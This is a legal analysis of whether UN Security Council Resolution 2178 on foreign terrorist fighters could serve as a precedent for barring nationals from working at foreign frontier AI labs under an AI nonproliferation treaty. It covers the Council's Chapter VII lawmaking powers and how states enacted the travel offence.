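# Foreign Fighter Laws as a Precedent for Barring Nationals from Foreign AI Labs

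## Resolution 2178 and the problem of AI staff moving abroad

On 24 September 2014 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 2178, which requires every UN member to make it a serious crime for its nationals to travel abroad to commit terrorist acts or to train for them. The Council was responding to the wars in Syria and Iraq, where more than 13,000 people from over 80 countries had by then joined the Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) or the Al-Nusra Front, al-Qaida's affiliate in Syria. All fifteen Council members voted in favour, at a summit that US President Barack Obama chaired.

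Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence by treaty face a problem that looks similar. If only some states agree to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI research, researchers in those states can take their knowledge to jobs in countries that still allow the work. Some advocates of such a treaty therefore want rules that still apply to people when they go abroad. Resolution 2178 imposed roughly that kind of rule on nearly every state at once, so it is a natural model to consider. The idea is hypothetical for now, since as of December 2026 no international agreement halts AI research and the Security Council has issued no order about the people who do it.

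### The summit of September 2014

The figure of 13,000 came from the UN team that monitors al-Qaida and the Taliban. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon gave it to the Council just after the vote as the number of people who had joined ISIL or Al-Nusra, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *7272nd meeting* (2014). Obama spoke next and said that more than 15,000 foreign fighters had travelled to Syria in recent years, many of whom had joined such groups. The two figures therefore measure different things, and neither man explained how his was estimated.

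The resolution defines "foreign terrorist fighters" as people who travel to a state other than their state of residence or nationality to commit, plan, prepare or join terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training. The Council feared that they would make wars longer and harder to settle, and would endanger the countries they came from and passed through. Obama spoke of fighters reaching Syria and then "slipping back across our borders". Extremists linked to ISIL had recently murdered two American journalists and a British aid worker, and the summit opened amid news that terrorists in Algeria had beheaded Hervé Gourdel, a French mountaineer. The United States had circulated its concept paper for the meeting only three weeks earlier.

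More than a hundred states sponsored the resolution. China and Russia did not, but they voted for it. The Council agreed that states should stop their people from joining ISIL. The disagreements recorded in the United Nations press release *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) were about the war and how to fight terrorism. Russia's foreign minister wanted consistency in fighting all terrorist groups and warned against interventions that empowered them. Syria's representative attacked those who had supported armed groups in his country. Argentina's president feared that a campaign careless about human rights would end up "feeding the monster".

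Obama called the resolution "legally binding", which is true of its main duties. The US Department of Justice's *Fact Sheet* separates what states must do from what the Council asks of them. States must suppress the recruiting, transporting, equipping and financing of foreign terrorist fighters. They must have laws under which they can prosecute the travellers and anyone who knowingly pays for or arranges the travel. They must also refuse entry or transit to anyone they have good reason to think is on the way to join the fighters. The Council only asks them to collect passenger lists from airlines and share information better.

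### What a frontier lab is

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, defines frontier AI as the most advanced AI models currently available. A frontier lab is an organisation that develops such models. Although they are called labs, the best-known examples are large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives briefed the Security Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

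Few organisations can do this work, because it takes enormous amounts of computing, often measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed AI treaty repeats an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. Training a model also takes people who can choose the training method, keep a run going across thousands of processors and recognise when it has gone wrong. They learn much of this on the job and take that knowledge with them when they leave.

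### The "talent flight" argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research.

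The obvious objection to a nonproliferation agreement is that someone outside it will continue developing ASI. *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) responds to this objection and acknowledges "talent flight" as one of the difficulties. The post argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so if even a handful move to countries outside the agreement, members lose scarce experts to rival programmes, which gain far more than the headcount suggests.

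MIRI also thinks that talent flight makes the other weaknesses of a partial agreement worse. A member state could cheat by moving its research to an unmonitored place abroad. An outsider that believes it is close to superintelligence may rush to build it, and other states, unsure whether they can stop the outsider, may then abandon the agreement and race as well. Experienced recruits would help both the cheating state and the outsider.

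The strength of the argument depends on whether the country receiving the researchers has advanced computer chips. The draft treaty works mainly by denying outsiders this hardware, and MIRI considers many of the dangers from non-members moot if those countries have no advanced chips. A brilliant engineer with no hardware to train models on poses little threat. Researchers abroad could still slowly reduce the coalition's hardware advantage by developing better algorithms, which lower the amount of computing a given model needs, but MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years to eliminate that advantage. On this account, losing a few researchers to a country without data centres does harm only slowly. The problem is far more serious if a country with many chips stays out of the treaty, because the same researchers can be useful there within weeks.

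MIRI argues all of this without giving figures for how many researchers matter, how many would leave or how far they would speed up a foreign programme. In 2014, by contrast, the Council was responding to thousands of actual travellers. Nobody can yet observe researchers fleeing a ban, because no ban exists. It is plausible that only a few people have the relevant expertise, given how few organisations train the largest models, but the size of the effect is a guess.

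MIRI proposes "do-not-assist" obligations that "travel with people and organizations". A state in the agreement, and everyone under its authority, could not lawfully fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable the banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to escape the rules would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes gentler measures, such as discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from visiting "rogue states", which it notes the US government already does for employees of some research offices. States would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and fund former AI developers' move into safer work, which would mean foreign labs had to offer them more money.

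Like Resolution 2178, MIRI's scheme works through the individual's own government and covers people who help as well as the person who goes abroad. It is broader in one respect, because a researcher could violate it at home by teaching or publishing.

### Why a treaty leaves a gap, and what the Council could add

Under one of the oldest rules of international law, set out in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent. A state that has not joined a treaty, known as a "non-party state", therefore does not breach it by letting a frontier lab operate. MIRI's draft is consistent with this rule. Its central ban applies to signatories, which must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-parties.

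Suppose country A has joined an AI agreement, but countries B and C have not. A frontier lab operates in B, while C has no lab but trains excellent engineers. Under the agreement, A can punish its own citizens for going to work in B. It cannot punish C's engineers for doing the same, and C has no duty to act. B can therefore staff its lab from C and any other country that stayed out. A rule on A's citizens achieves less as more countries stay out.

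A decision of the Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter would apply to C. Chapter VII lets the Council take binding measures once it finds a threat to the peace, and every state promised to carry out such decisions when it joined the UN. The UN has 193 members, so almost every state is bound. Taiwan, where a single company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, has no UN seat of its own, and this exception matters for AI. North Korea shows how a Chapter VII obligation differs from a treaty obligation. It withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but in 2006 the Council ordered it under Chapter VII to give up its nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea kept them, so a binding order does not guarantee compliance.

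If the Council can bind C, it can also bind B, and it could order B to shut the lab, which raises the question of why it would target the staff instead. That question hardly arose in 2014. The Council did demand that foreign terrorist fighters lay down their arms, but nobody expected ISIL to comply, while the fighters' home governments might. A lab in B is under a government that can obey an order to shut it. A duty about staff therefore makes most sense as a fallback, for cases where B defies the Council or where the Council can agree to restrain everybody's engineers but not to confront B.

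### Where matters stand in December 2026

The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. As Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These proposals concern AI systems and their uses, and would not restrict where engineers work.

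That same week, the United States and China, the two countries that MIRI's plan needs first, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). This agreement falls far short of a joint halt. Days earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

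States did not agree on a treaty in November either. A Stanford University study, AI100, found that the declarations from several years of AI summits had no legal force, according to the Russian daily Kommersant in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to work toward a multilateral framework for AI risk, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

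### How to test the comparison

If the definition of a foreign terrorist fighter in Resolution 2178 (2014) referred to "work for a prohibited AI lab" instead of "terrorist acts", some of the resolution's measures would still work and others would not. Those that still worked could be used against any foreign enterprise the Council has banned, while the rest must depend on some fact about terrorism.

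A few parts of the precedent do not seem specific to terrorism. A state can usually make laws for its own citizens wherever they are, and it can punish people at home who recruit or pay them.

Other parts of the comparison look weaker. Terrorist violence was already a crime more or less everywhere, so the new offence only made people guilty sooner, when they travelled rather than when they attacked. AI research is lawful until somebody bans it. The UN had also put ISIL and Al-Nusra on a sanctions list before the resolution passed, but no list of forbidden labs exists. Iraq's government wanted the foreign recruits gone, and Syria's was fighting the groups they joined, but a country with a frontier lab would probably welcome the new staff, give them visas and refuse to hand over evidence against them. Programmers, unlike fighters, may also be able to do their work without travelling.

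Each of these suspicions can be checked against what happened after 2014. If prosecutors won mostly by proving that the traveller had joined a listed group, an AI version of these laws would first need a list of labs. If cases failed because prosecutors couldn't get evidence from abroad, similar cases would be even harder to win when the host government protects its lab. And if courts accepted limits on leaving the country because the traveller intended violence, a government that wants to stop somebody from taking a job will need a different justification.

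## How the Security Council makes law for every state

In the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, every member promises to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The wording does not limit this promise to terrorism, so in principle the Council could use the procedure behind Resolution 2178 to impose a duty concerning AI staff. States have argued since 2001 about whether the Council should write general rules for the whole world.

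### From a threat to a binding order

The procedure begins with Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or "decide what measures shall be taken". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the phrase broadly. On 18 September 2014, six days before the summit on foreign fighters, it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in Africa, but it imposed no binding duties. To create such duties, the Council must order measures as well as make a finding.

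Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Its list of examples, which includes cutting economic relations, transport links and diplomatic ties, opens with the words "These may include". The ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), a ruling by the war crimes tribunal that the Council had created for the former Yugoslavia, treats the list as illustrative and holds that any measure qualifies if it does not involve force. On that reading, an order to create a new crime can qualify even though it looks rather unlike the listed examples. The Council seldom specifies which article it is relying on, and in Resolution 2178 it cited only Chapter VII as a whole.

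Article 2(7) of the UN Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and few matters are more domestic than a criminal code. The article makes an exception for "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII, but the sponsors of the 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction said it was not about enforcement, which makes the exception slightly awkward to rely on. They meant that the resolution did not authorise force or sanctions, and a lawyer would probably answer that a threat to international peace is no longer a domestic matter anyway. Still, the exception fits an embargo better than it fits an order to rewrite a penal code.

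Members agree under Article 25 to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all of them must act or only some. The Council can therefore bind states that have done nothing wrong. The ICTY judges described Chapter VII powers as coercive toward the offending state and mandatory for all the others, which in the case of AI would include a country with good engineers but no frontier lab. The duty falls on the state and not directly on the person, so a would-be fighter or an engineer commits a crime only if a national legislature has criminalized the conduct.

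Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over obligations under any other international agreement. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this rule to a Council decision in 1992. Libya was refusing to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, arguing that a 1971 aviation treaty allowed it to try them at home. It asked the Court for protection while the case went on, and the Council meanwhile ordered it to hand the men over. The Court denied Libya's request because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order took priority over the treaty.

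If the Security Council ordered a state to restrain its engineers, the state therefore could not excuse itself by citing a trade or free-movement treaty with the country that hosts the lab. A constitution is not an international agreement. It would not excuse the state under international law either, but it might stop a parliament or a national court from complying.

Nine of the Council's fifteen members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against. Article 27 says "concurring votes", but by long practice an abstention does not block a decision. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures against itself. No permanent member was willing to protect ISIL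 with a veto, whereas the United States and China both have frontier AI labs and could veto measures aimed at them.

### Which paragraphs bind

A Chapter VII resolution usually mixes orders with requests, and the verb at the head of each paragraph is the main clue to which is which. The text of Resolution 2178 that the United Nations published has several grades:

| Paragraph | Verb | What the Council wanted from states | Usual reading |
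|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | urges | Exchange information on terrorists' movements faster | Request |
| 4 | calls upon | Cooperate against the threat, including by preventing radicalisation and rehabilitating returning fighters | Request |
| 5 | decides | Prevent and suppress recruiting, organising, transporting, equipping and financing | Order |
| 6 | decides | Make the travel, and paying for or arranging it, a serious crime | Order |
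| 8 | decides | Refuse entry or transit to people credibly believed to be on their way to commit these acts | Order |
| 9 | calls upon | Make airlines supply passenger information in advance | Request |

Paragraphs 4 and 5 both cover recruitment and money, but only paragraph 5 is binding, so a state that lets recruiters work openly breaches it. Rehabilitation of returning fighters appears only in paragraph 4, which is a request, so a state can jail every returning fighter and attempt no rehabilitation without breaching the resolution. States must comply with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law when they carry out paragraph 5, and paragraph 8 does not oblige them to turn away their own nationals or permanent residents.

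"Urges" is a request. "Calls upon" usually is too, but in 1971 the ICJ held that states had to obey a paragraph beginning with "calls upon", about dealings with South Africa over Namibia. The Court considered the resolution's wording, the discussions leading to it and the Charter provisions it invoked, and did not treat the verb as decisive.

States had a similar dispute in 2024 over Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza without citing Chapter VII. The United States called the resolution non-binding. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen among the states that said it was binding.

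The Council may not strictly need to cite Chapter VII to bind states. Brazil and Algeria argued in 2004 that Article 25 already makes its decisions binding. Spain answered that citing the chapter removes any doubt and also sends a political message. Anyone drafting a duty about AI staff would want both the citation and the word "decides".

### The legislative resolutions

Until 2001, the Council's binding measures responded to particular conflicts. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik 2005) reviews the 1990s, when the Council administered territories, drew borders and set up criminal tribunals, and finds that each measure was meant to restore peace in a specific place. Resolution 1373 differed because it had the marks of a legislative resolution: it imposed general and abstract duties on every state, with no end date.

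The Council passed Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The meeting began at 10:50 p.m. and lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The Council found that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security, so its finding covered all international terrorism as well as the attacks themselves.

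Every state then had to make it a crime to raise money for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of those who commit them, and treat the acts themselves as serious crimes with punishments to match. States also had to help with one another's criminal investigations, including by supplying evidence. The Council did not define terrorism, so each government had to decide what counted as terrorism under its own laws.

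Much of the part about money came from a 1999 treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which did not yet have enough parties to enter into force. The Council only called upon states to join the convention, but it ordered them to do much of what the convention required. Nearly every state has since joined, so most states consented to these rules only after the Council had imposed them.

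Resolution 1540, of 28 April 2004, was bolder in one way, because the Council acted mainly on what terrorists might do next. The resolution was not a response to the sarin attack on the Tokyo metro or the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, though Britain could point to both. It found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is itself a threat to international peace and security, according to the text printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004).

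States had to pass laws forbidding "non-state actors" to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tried. They also had to guard dangerous materials and control exports. Unlike in 2001, the Council specified that the new obligations would not alter rights and duties under the three main weapons conventions.

Resolution 1540 is the closest of these to what an AI rule would need, because it covers a dangerous technology and the people who might spread it. Its phrase "non-state actors" is a difficulty, though, because the American delegate explained it as those "not authorized by the State". That leaves out a government's own programme and presumably any company working with its government's permission, which a frontier lab in a non-party state would normally have.

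Resolution 2178 followed ten years later. The Council again found that terrorism is one of the most serious threats to peace, and it presented the new travel offence as an extension of its 2001 order to bring terrorists to justice. Resolution 2396, adopted unanimously in December 2017 on the same finding, dealt largely with returning fighters. It also made the Council's 2014 request for airline passenger information binding, a step the Council can take once enough states have got used to a request.

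Scholars differ on which resolutions count as legislation. Wang includes Resolution 1422 of 2002, which shielded some peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. Hou (2023) adds resolutions against migrant smuggling, although the best known covered only the seas off Libya and ran for a year at a time. Resolution 2462 of 2019 also broadened the offence of financing terrorism. Most of the resolutions on any version of the list concern terrorism.

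### The argument over whether the Council may legislate

Two articles in the *American Journal of International Law* framed the academic debate. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, welcomed legislation by the Council, provided it was used prudently, because ordinary lawmaking had fallen behind the world's needs. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, was more guarded, and described some writers' claims that the Council had in effect replaced treaty-making as revolutionary, because lawyers had long agreed that the world has no legislature. Talmon still accepted that the Council could legislate within its mandate to keep the peace.

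Governments had the same argument in public on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote on Resolution 1540. More than a quarter of the UN's 191 members had asked to speak, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Critics objected to who was making the rules, but hardly anyone disputed that terrorists with such weapons would be a danger.

Algeria's ambassador said that the Charter gives the Council responsibility for peace but no mandate to legislate for the international community. Indonesia and Cuba argued that a state takes on legal obligations only by agreeing to them. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and raised concerns about the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote.

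Pakistan objected that the Council was a poor overseer of nonproliferation because five of its fifteen members had both nuclear weapons and a veto. Its ambassador also disputed the finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39, arguing that the danger might be real but was not imminent. Pakistan had its own reasons for unease, because it had recently uncovered a smuggling network that involved its nationals.

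The sponsors mostly answered that the matter was urgent. Existing treaties dealt with states' weapons and did little about terrorists, and a new treaty could take years. Britain's delegate said that only the Council could act "with the necessary speed and authority". Singapore's delegate agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time for one. Russia's delegate said the Council was obliged, as well as entitled, to take binding measures. France stressed that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and procedures.

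Spain, a co-sponsor, was the most frank. Its delegate said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore preferably act by consensus, after consulting states outside it. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing on the resolution from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that such resolutions create law much faster than treaty-making usually does. It adds that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the monitoring committee and supportive states could get all states to carry it out.

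Some states took a middle position. Switzerland would accept Council legislation only in exceptional circumstances and for an urgent need, and wanted the rules to be provisional. Algeria doubted the Council's mandate but thought it should act in this case, and asked for treaty talks to start at the same time. The Council initially set up its monitoring committee for two years but has since extended the committee's term to 2032, and no general treaty has replaced the resolution.

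One exchange is directly relevant to an AI agreement because it concerned states that had not joined the weapons treaties. New Zealand liked the draft partly because it would restrain states that "have deliberately chosen to stand outside" those treaties. India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, replied that it would reject any reading of the resolution that bound it to duties from treaties it had not signed. The United States gave assurances that the resolution would not force any state to adopt the treaties.

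The resolution could satisfy both camps because it required India to control its smugglers but did not restrict its arsenal. A duty about AI staff leaves less room for such a compromise. Its whole purpose would be to make states help deprive a lab of staff even though they had chosen not to join the agreement restricting the lab's work. Those states would have a stronger form of India's objection.

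The defenders seem to have the better case on the Charter's wording. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", whether or not it comes from a single country or crisis, and Article 48 provides for measures that every member must carry out. The critics' points about consent and representation are serious, but they are better reasons to use the power rarely than to deny that it exists. Pakistan's point about imminence is harder to judge, because Article 39 does not require a threat to be imminent, but a less imminent threat is a weaker excuse for skipping a treaty.

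Practice also supports the defenders. The Council adopted Resolutions 1373, 1540, 2178 and 2396 with no votes against. Even Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540, although its ambassador told the Council straight after the vote that it "cannot legislate for the world". By the resolution's tenth anniversary, states had taken more than 30,000 measures to implement it, according to a summary of a speech by the UN's Deputy Secretary-General (United Nations, 2014). That is roughly half of the 64,076 possible measures that Wang says the monitoring committee identified in 2016.

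This acquiescence is weaker evidence than it looks. Pakistan agreed to the draft only after the sponsors had revised it three times. Governments also had their own reasons to outlaw terrorist fundraising and black markets in nuclear material, so their compliance does not prove that they accept the Council's right to give such orders. A better test would be a rule that a large group of states disliked. The Council has not tried one, and a ban on staffing foreign AI labs might well be the first.

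Wang rejects the idea that the Council ever acquired a general legislative power, but still concludes that the resolutions bind. On this account the Council misused a power it had rather than acting without one, a difference that hardly matters to a government wondering whether it must comply. Wang also finds that the Council has largely stopped adopting such resolutions over the past decade, after the trouble over Resolution 1540, and that world politics has made any expansion of the practice impossible. The resolutions of 2017 and 2019 fit this finding fairly well, because they extended states' existing rules on terrorism rather than opening a new subject.

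### Who can overrule the Council

A government that thinks a resolution is unlawful has almost nowhere to challenge it. The best-known ruling on the Council's powers came in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb facing trial at the ICTY. He argued that the Council had no authority to create a criminal court and that the tribunal therefore could not try him. The prosecutor replied that the tribunal could not review its own creation, and the trial judges agreed. The appeals judges disagreed, reasoning that any court must be able to establish whether it has jurisdiction. They could therefore examine the legality of the Council's act for that one purpose, without acting as a constitutional court for the UN.

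The judges held that the Council is not "unbound by law". The UN Charter created it, and even its finding of a threat to the peace must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. But they also regarded a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept", and observed that the wider the Council's discretion, the less a court can review. Review would matter most where a resolution plainly contradicted those purposes and principles. They found no such contradiction in Tadić's case and upheld the tribunal as a measure under Article 41.

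The judges could easily accept the threat finding because there was a war in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić no longer disputed that it threatened the peace. *Tadić* therefore did not decide whether the Council may make such a finding about a whole class of future conduct, as it did in Resolution 1540. The judges left the Council so much discretion that such a finding would probably be upheld.

In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN organs. It can consider whether a resolution is valid if a question already before it depends on the answer, and it did so in that opinion. But it is hard for a state to bring such a question before the court, because a state cannot sue the Council and can sue other states only with their consent.

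Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and other UN bodies may ask with the Assembly's permission. A single government would have to persuade the Assembly to ask, and the opinion would not be binding. Individuals have had more success, at least in Europe, where courts have struck down some measures implementing Council sanctions.

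Legislative resolutions have no end date, so they stay in force until the Council decides to repeal them, which takes nine votes and no veto. A single permanent member can therefore keep a rule in force even if the other 192 member states want it repealed. In 2004 Algeria asked for a sunset clause, at least for the committee monitoring Resolution 1540. States worried about a permanent rule on AI staff could ask for a sunset clause on the rule itself.

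## The travel offence and how states enacted it

Paragraph 6 of Security Council Resolution 2178 requires every state to have a travel offence, a crime of travelling or trying to travel abroad for a terrorist purpose. To comply, some states punish the journey itself, some punish joining a terrorist group, and a few punish merely being in a prohibited area. The choice of offence determines how much prosecutors have to prove.

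### What paragraph 6 requires

A state must be able to prosecute its own nationals wherever they set out from. If a French citizen living in Turkey crosses into Syria to join ISIL, France needs a law that covers him. Lawyers call a state's power to punish its nationals for what they do abroad active nationality jurisdiction. States can normally choose whether to use this power, but the Council made it compulsory for this crime. Paragraph 6 also extends to anyone who leaves from the state's territory, so France's law must cover a Tunisian student who flies out of Paris to join ISIL.

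The criminal act is travelling, or attempting to travel, to a state other than the person's state of residence or nationality. The traveller does not have to arrive or hurt anybody.

The condition about the destination leaves a gap. Someone with British and Syrian passports who goes to fight in Syria is travelling to a state of nationality, so paragraph 6 does not oblige Britain to make the trip a crime. It also does not oblige Germany to punish a Syrian refugee who goes back to fight. The Council knew about the problem of dual nationals but dealt with it only in the preamble, which creates no duty and, in the text the United Nations published, urges states to take action "as appropriate". Capone notes in *Countering foreign terrorist fighters* that the phrase "States of residence" is also unclear.

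The travel offence makes an ordinary flight a crime if its purpose is violence or training. Prosecutors have to infer that purpose from what the traveller said and did.

States must also be able to prosecute people who help the traveller. One offence covers anyone who wilfully gives or collects money, intending or knowing that it will pay for the trip. A brother who buys the ticket knowing its purpose is guilty even if he disapproves of the trip. Another offence covers anyone who wilfully organises or facilitates the travel, including recruiters. Both apply to a state's nationals anywhere and to everybody on its territory, so the police can arrest a recruiter who never leaves home. An AI version of these offences could cover headhunters and relocation agents, who would be much easier to arrest than an engineer who has already left.

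Paragraph 5 covers more than paragraph 6 but leaves states more choice of method. It requires them to "prevent and suppress" the equipping of foreign terrorist fighters and the financing of their travel and activities. They may do this through the criminal law or by other means, such as closing bank accounts.

Paragraph 6 requires states to have serious offences in their law "sufficient to provide the ability to prosecute and to penalize". The Council did not set a minimum sentence or require states to charge every traveller, though the same paragraph recalls their duty from 2001 to bring terrorists to justice. A state whose laws were already broad enough did not have to pass a new one. Ambos (2014), a German judge and professor of criminal law, argued in *¿Mi terrorista, tu terrorista?* that Germany's laws were broad enough, because its criminal code already punished making contact with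 a foreign terrorist group and even leaving the country to do so.

The resolution does not itself make anyone a criminal. Peters (2014), in *Security Council Resolution 2178 (2014)*, noted that the Council addresses individuals directly when it "demands" that fighters disarm, and asked whether this puts them under an international legal obligation. But no court could convict a suspect under the resolution alone, according to *Res. 2178 is no basis for criminal sanctions* (2014). The post compares the resolution to the older "suppression conventions", treaties in which states promise to outlaw some conduct under their own laws.

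Paragraph 8 requires states to refuse entry or transit when they have credible information about the traveller, except for travel needed for court proceedings. States need not turn away their own nationals or permanent residents, so the duty falls mostly on the countries along the route. With such information, Turkey had to stop a Belgian heading for Syria, but Belgium did not have to refuse him entry when he returned.

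### A crime that rests on an undefined word

The offence depends on the terms "terrorist acts" and "terrorist training", but the Council did not define terrorism. It had also left terrorism undefined in 2001, when Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said, "What looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism."

In *Back to post-9/11 panic?*, published by Just Security the day before the vote on Resolution 2178, Martin Scheinin, the first UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned against repeating the omission. He argued that a government whose definition of terrorism includes peaceful campaigns by indigenous groups for self-determination could use paragraph 6 to treat a trip abroad to train such a group, even in human rights, as a serious crime, and tell critics that the UN had ordered it to. Scheinin thought this entirely realistic and pointed to China's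 treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's northwest.

Ambos made much the same complaint after the vote, but more harshly. He argued that most UN members lean authoritarian, so leaving the definition to each of them was either naive or a disgraceful ploy by those governments to get the highest international approval for oppressing their opponents. Peters was milder, calling the duties to criminalise "quite far reaching".

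The worry was plausible. Earlier in 2014 Saudi Arabia had outlawed fighting abroad, and the regulations that followed classed promoting atheism as terrorism.

The Council could have used the definition in its Resolution 1566, of 2004, which describes terrorism as acts that meet all three of these conditions: they are intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages; their purpose is to terrorise people or to coerce a government or an international organisation; and they are already offences under the international treaties against terrorism. Scheinin and Ambos both wanted the Council to repeat this definition.

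A travel offence tied to the 2004 definition in Resolution 1566 could have missed a man who went to Syria to fight with a rifle. Ben Saul, an international lawyer at the University of Sydney, explains in The Global Observatory's *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism* (2021) that states negotiated the treaties behind that definition one at a time, in reaction to particular methods such as bombings and hostage-taking. The treaties do not cover attacks with small arms, which are the most common kind, and the definition also leaves out attacks on property and infrastructure. Saul also finds that the definition has had no appreciable influence on national laws.

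Leaving "terrorism" undefined also caused practical problems. Many extradition laws require "dual criminality", meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If a suspect's conduct counts as terrorism in one state but not in another, the second state may be unable to extradite the suspect or try the case itself. Capone cites estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 foreigners had joined the conflicts in the Middle East, but without an agreed definition it is very hard for researchers to say how many of them were foreign *terrorist* fighters.

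The resolution was at least clear about its main target. Paragraph 10 stresses the "particular and urgent need" to act against fighters associated with ISIL, Al-Nusra and other al-Qaida offshoots that the Council's sanctions committee had designated. Around the time of the vote, the committee listed 14 more people and two entities, according to the Charity & Security Network. Security Council Report (2014), a group that follows the Council's work, noted that most of those it described were listed after states gave evidence that those people had financed or facilitated fighters' travel.

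This reply is partly right. The list gave every government a common minimum, and no state could plausibly say that ISIL fell outside its duty. But it did not limit which other groups governments could cover. Scheinin had suggested such a limit, confining the measures to people and groups associated with al-Qaida wherever possible, and the Council did not adopt it. A policy brief by the Global Center on Cooperative Security, *Addressing the Foreign Terrorist Fighters Phenomenon from a European Union Perspective* (2014), likewise concluded that limiting the resolution to the Syrian conflict or to blacklisted organisations would have reduced the danger of abuse.

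The brief also raises a problem with the definition of a foreign terrorist fighter, which includes acts "in connection with armed conflict". Some lawyers feared that this classed people who fight within the laws of war as terrorists. Others replied that the traveller must always have a terrorist purpose, even in wartime. The wording supports either reading.

Drafters of a rule on AI work could define its scope with a number, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, whereas the Council had only a contested word. A government could still stretch the rule to cover emigrants it dislikes, but other governments could more easily show that it had done so.

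### When a listed group won the war

In December 2024, rebels led by Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. HTS had grown out of Al-Nusra, one of the two groups that Resolution 2178 names, and the UN list treated them as the same organisation. The leader of HTS, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president the following month. His entry on the UN list, amended as late as 16 October 2025, still described him as the leader of Al-Nusra.

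Governments then removed the listings over nearly two years. The United States revoked HTS's status as a "foreign terrorist organization" in July 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*, and Britain lifted its ban on the group that October. In November the Security Council took al-Sharaa off its list. China abstained from the vote, citing concern about foreign fighters in Syria. The United States also removed him from its blacklist, and within days he shook President Trump's hand at the White House, as a photograph in New Vision's *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (2026) shows.

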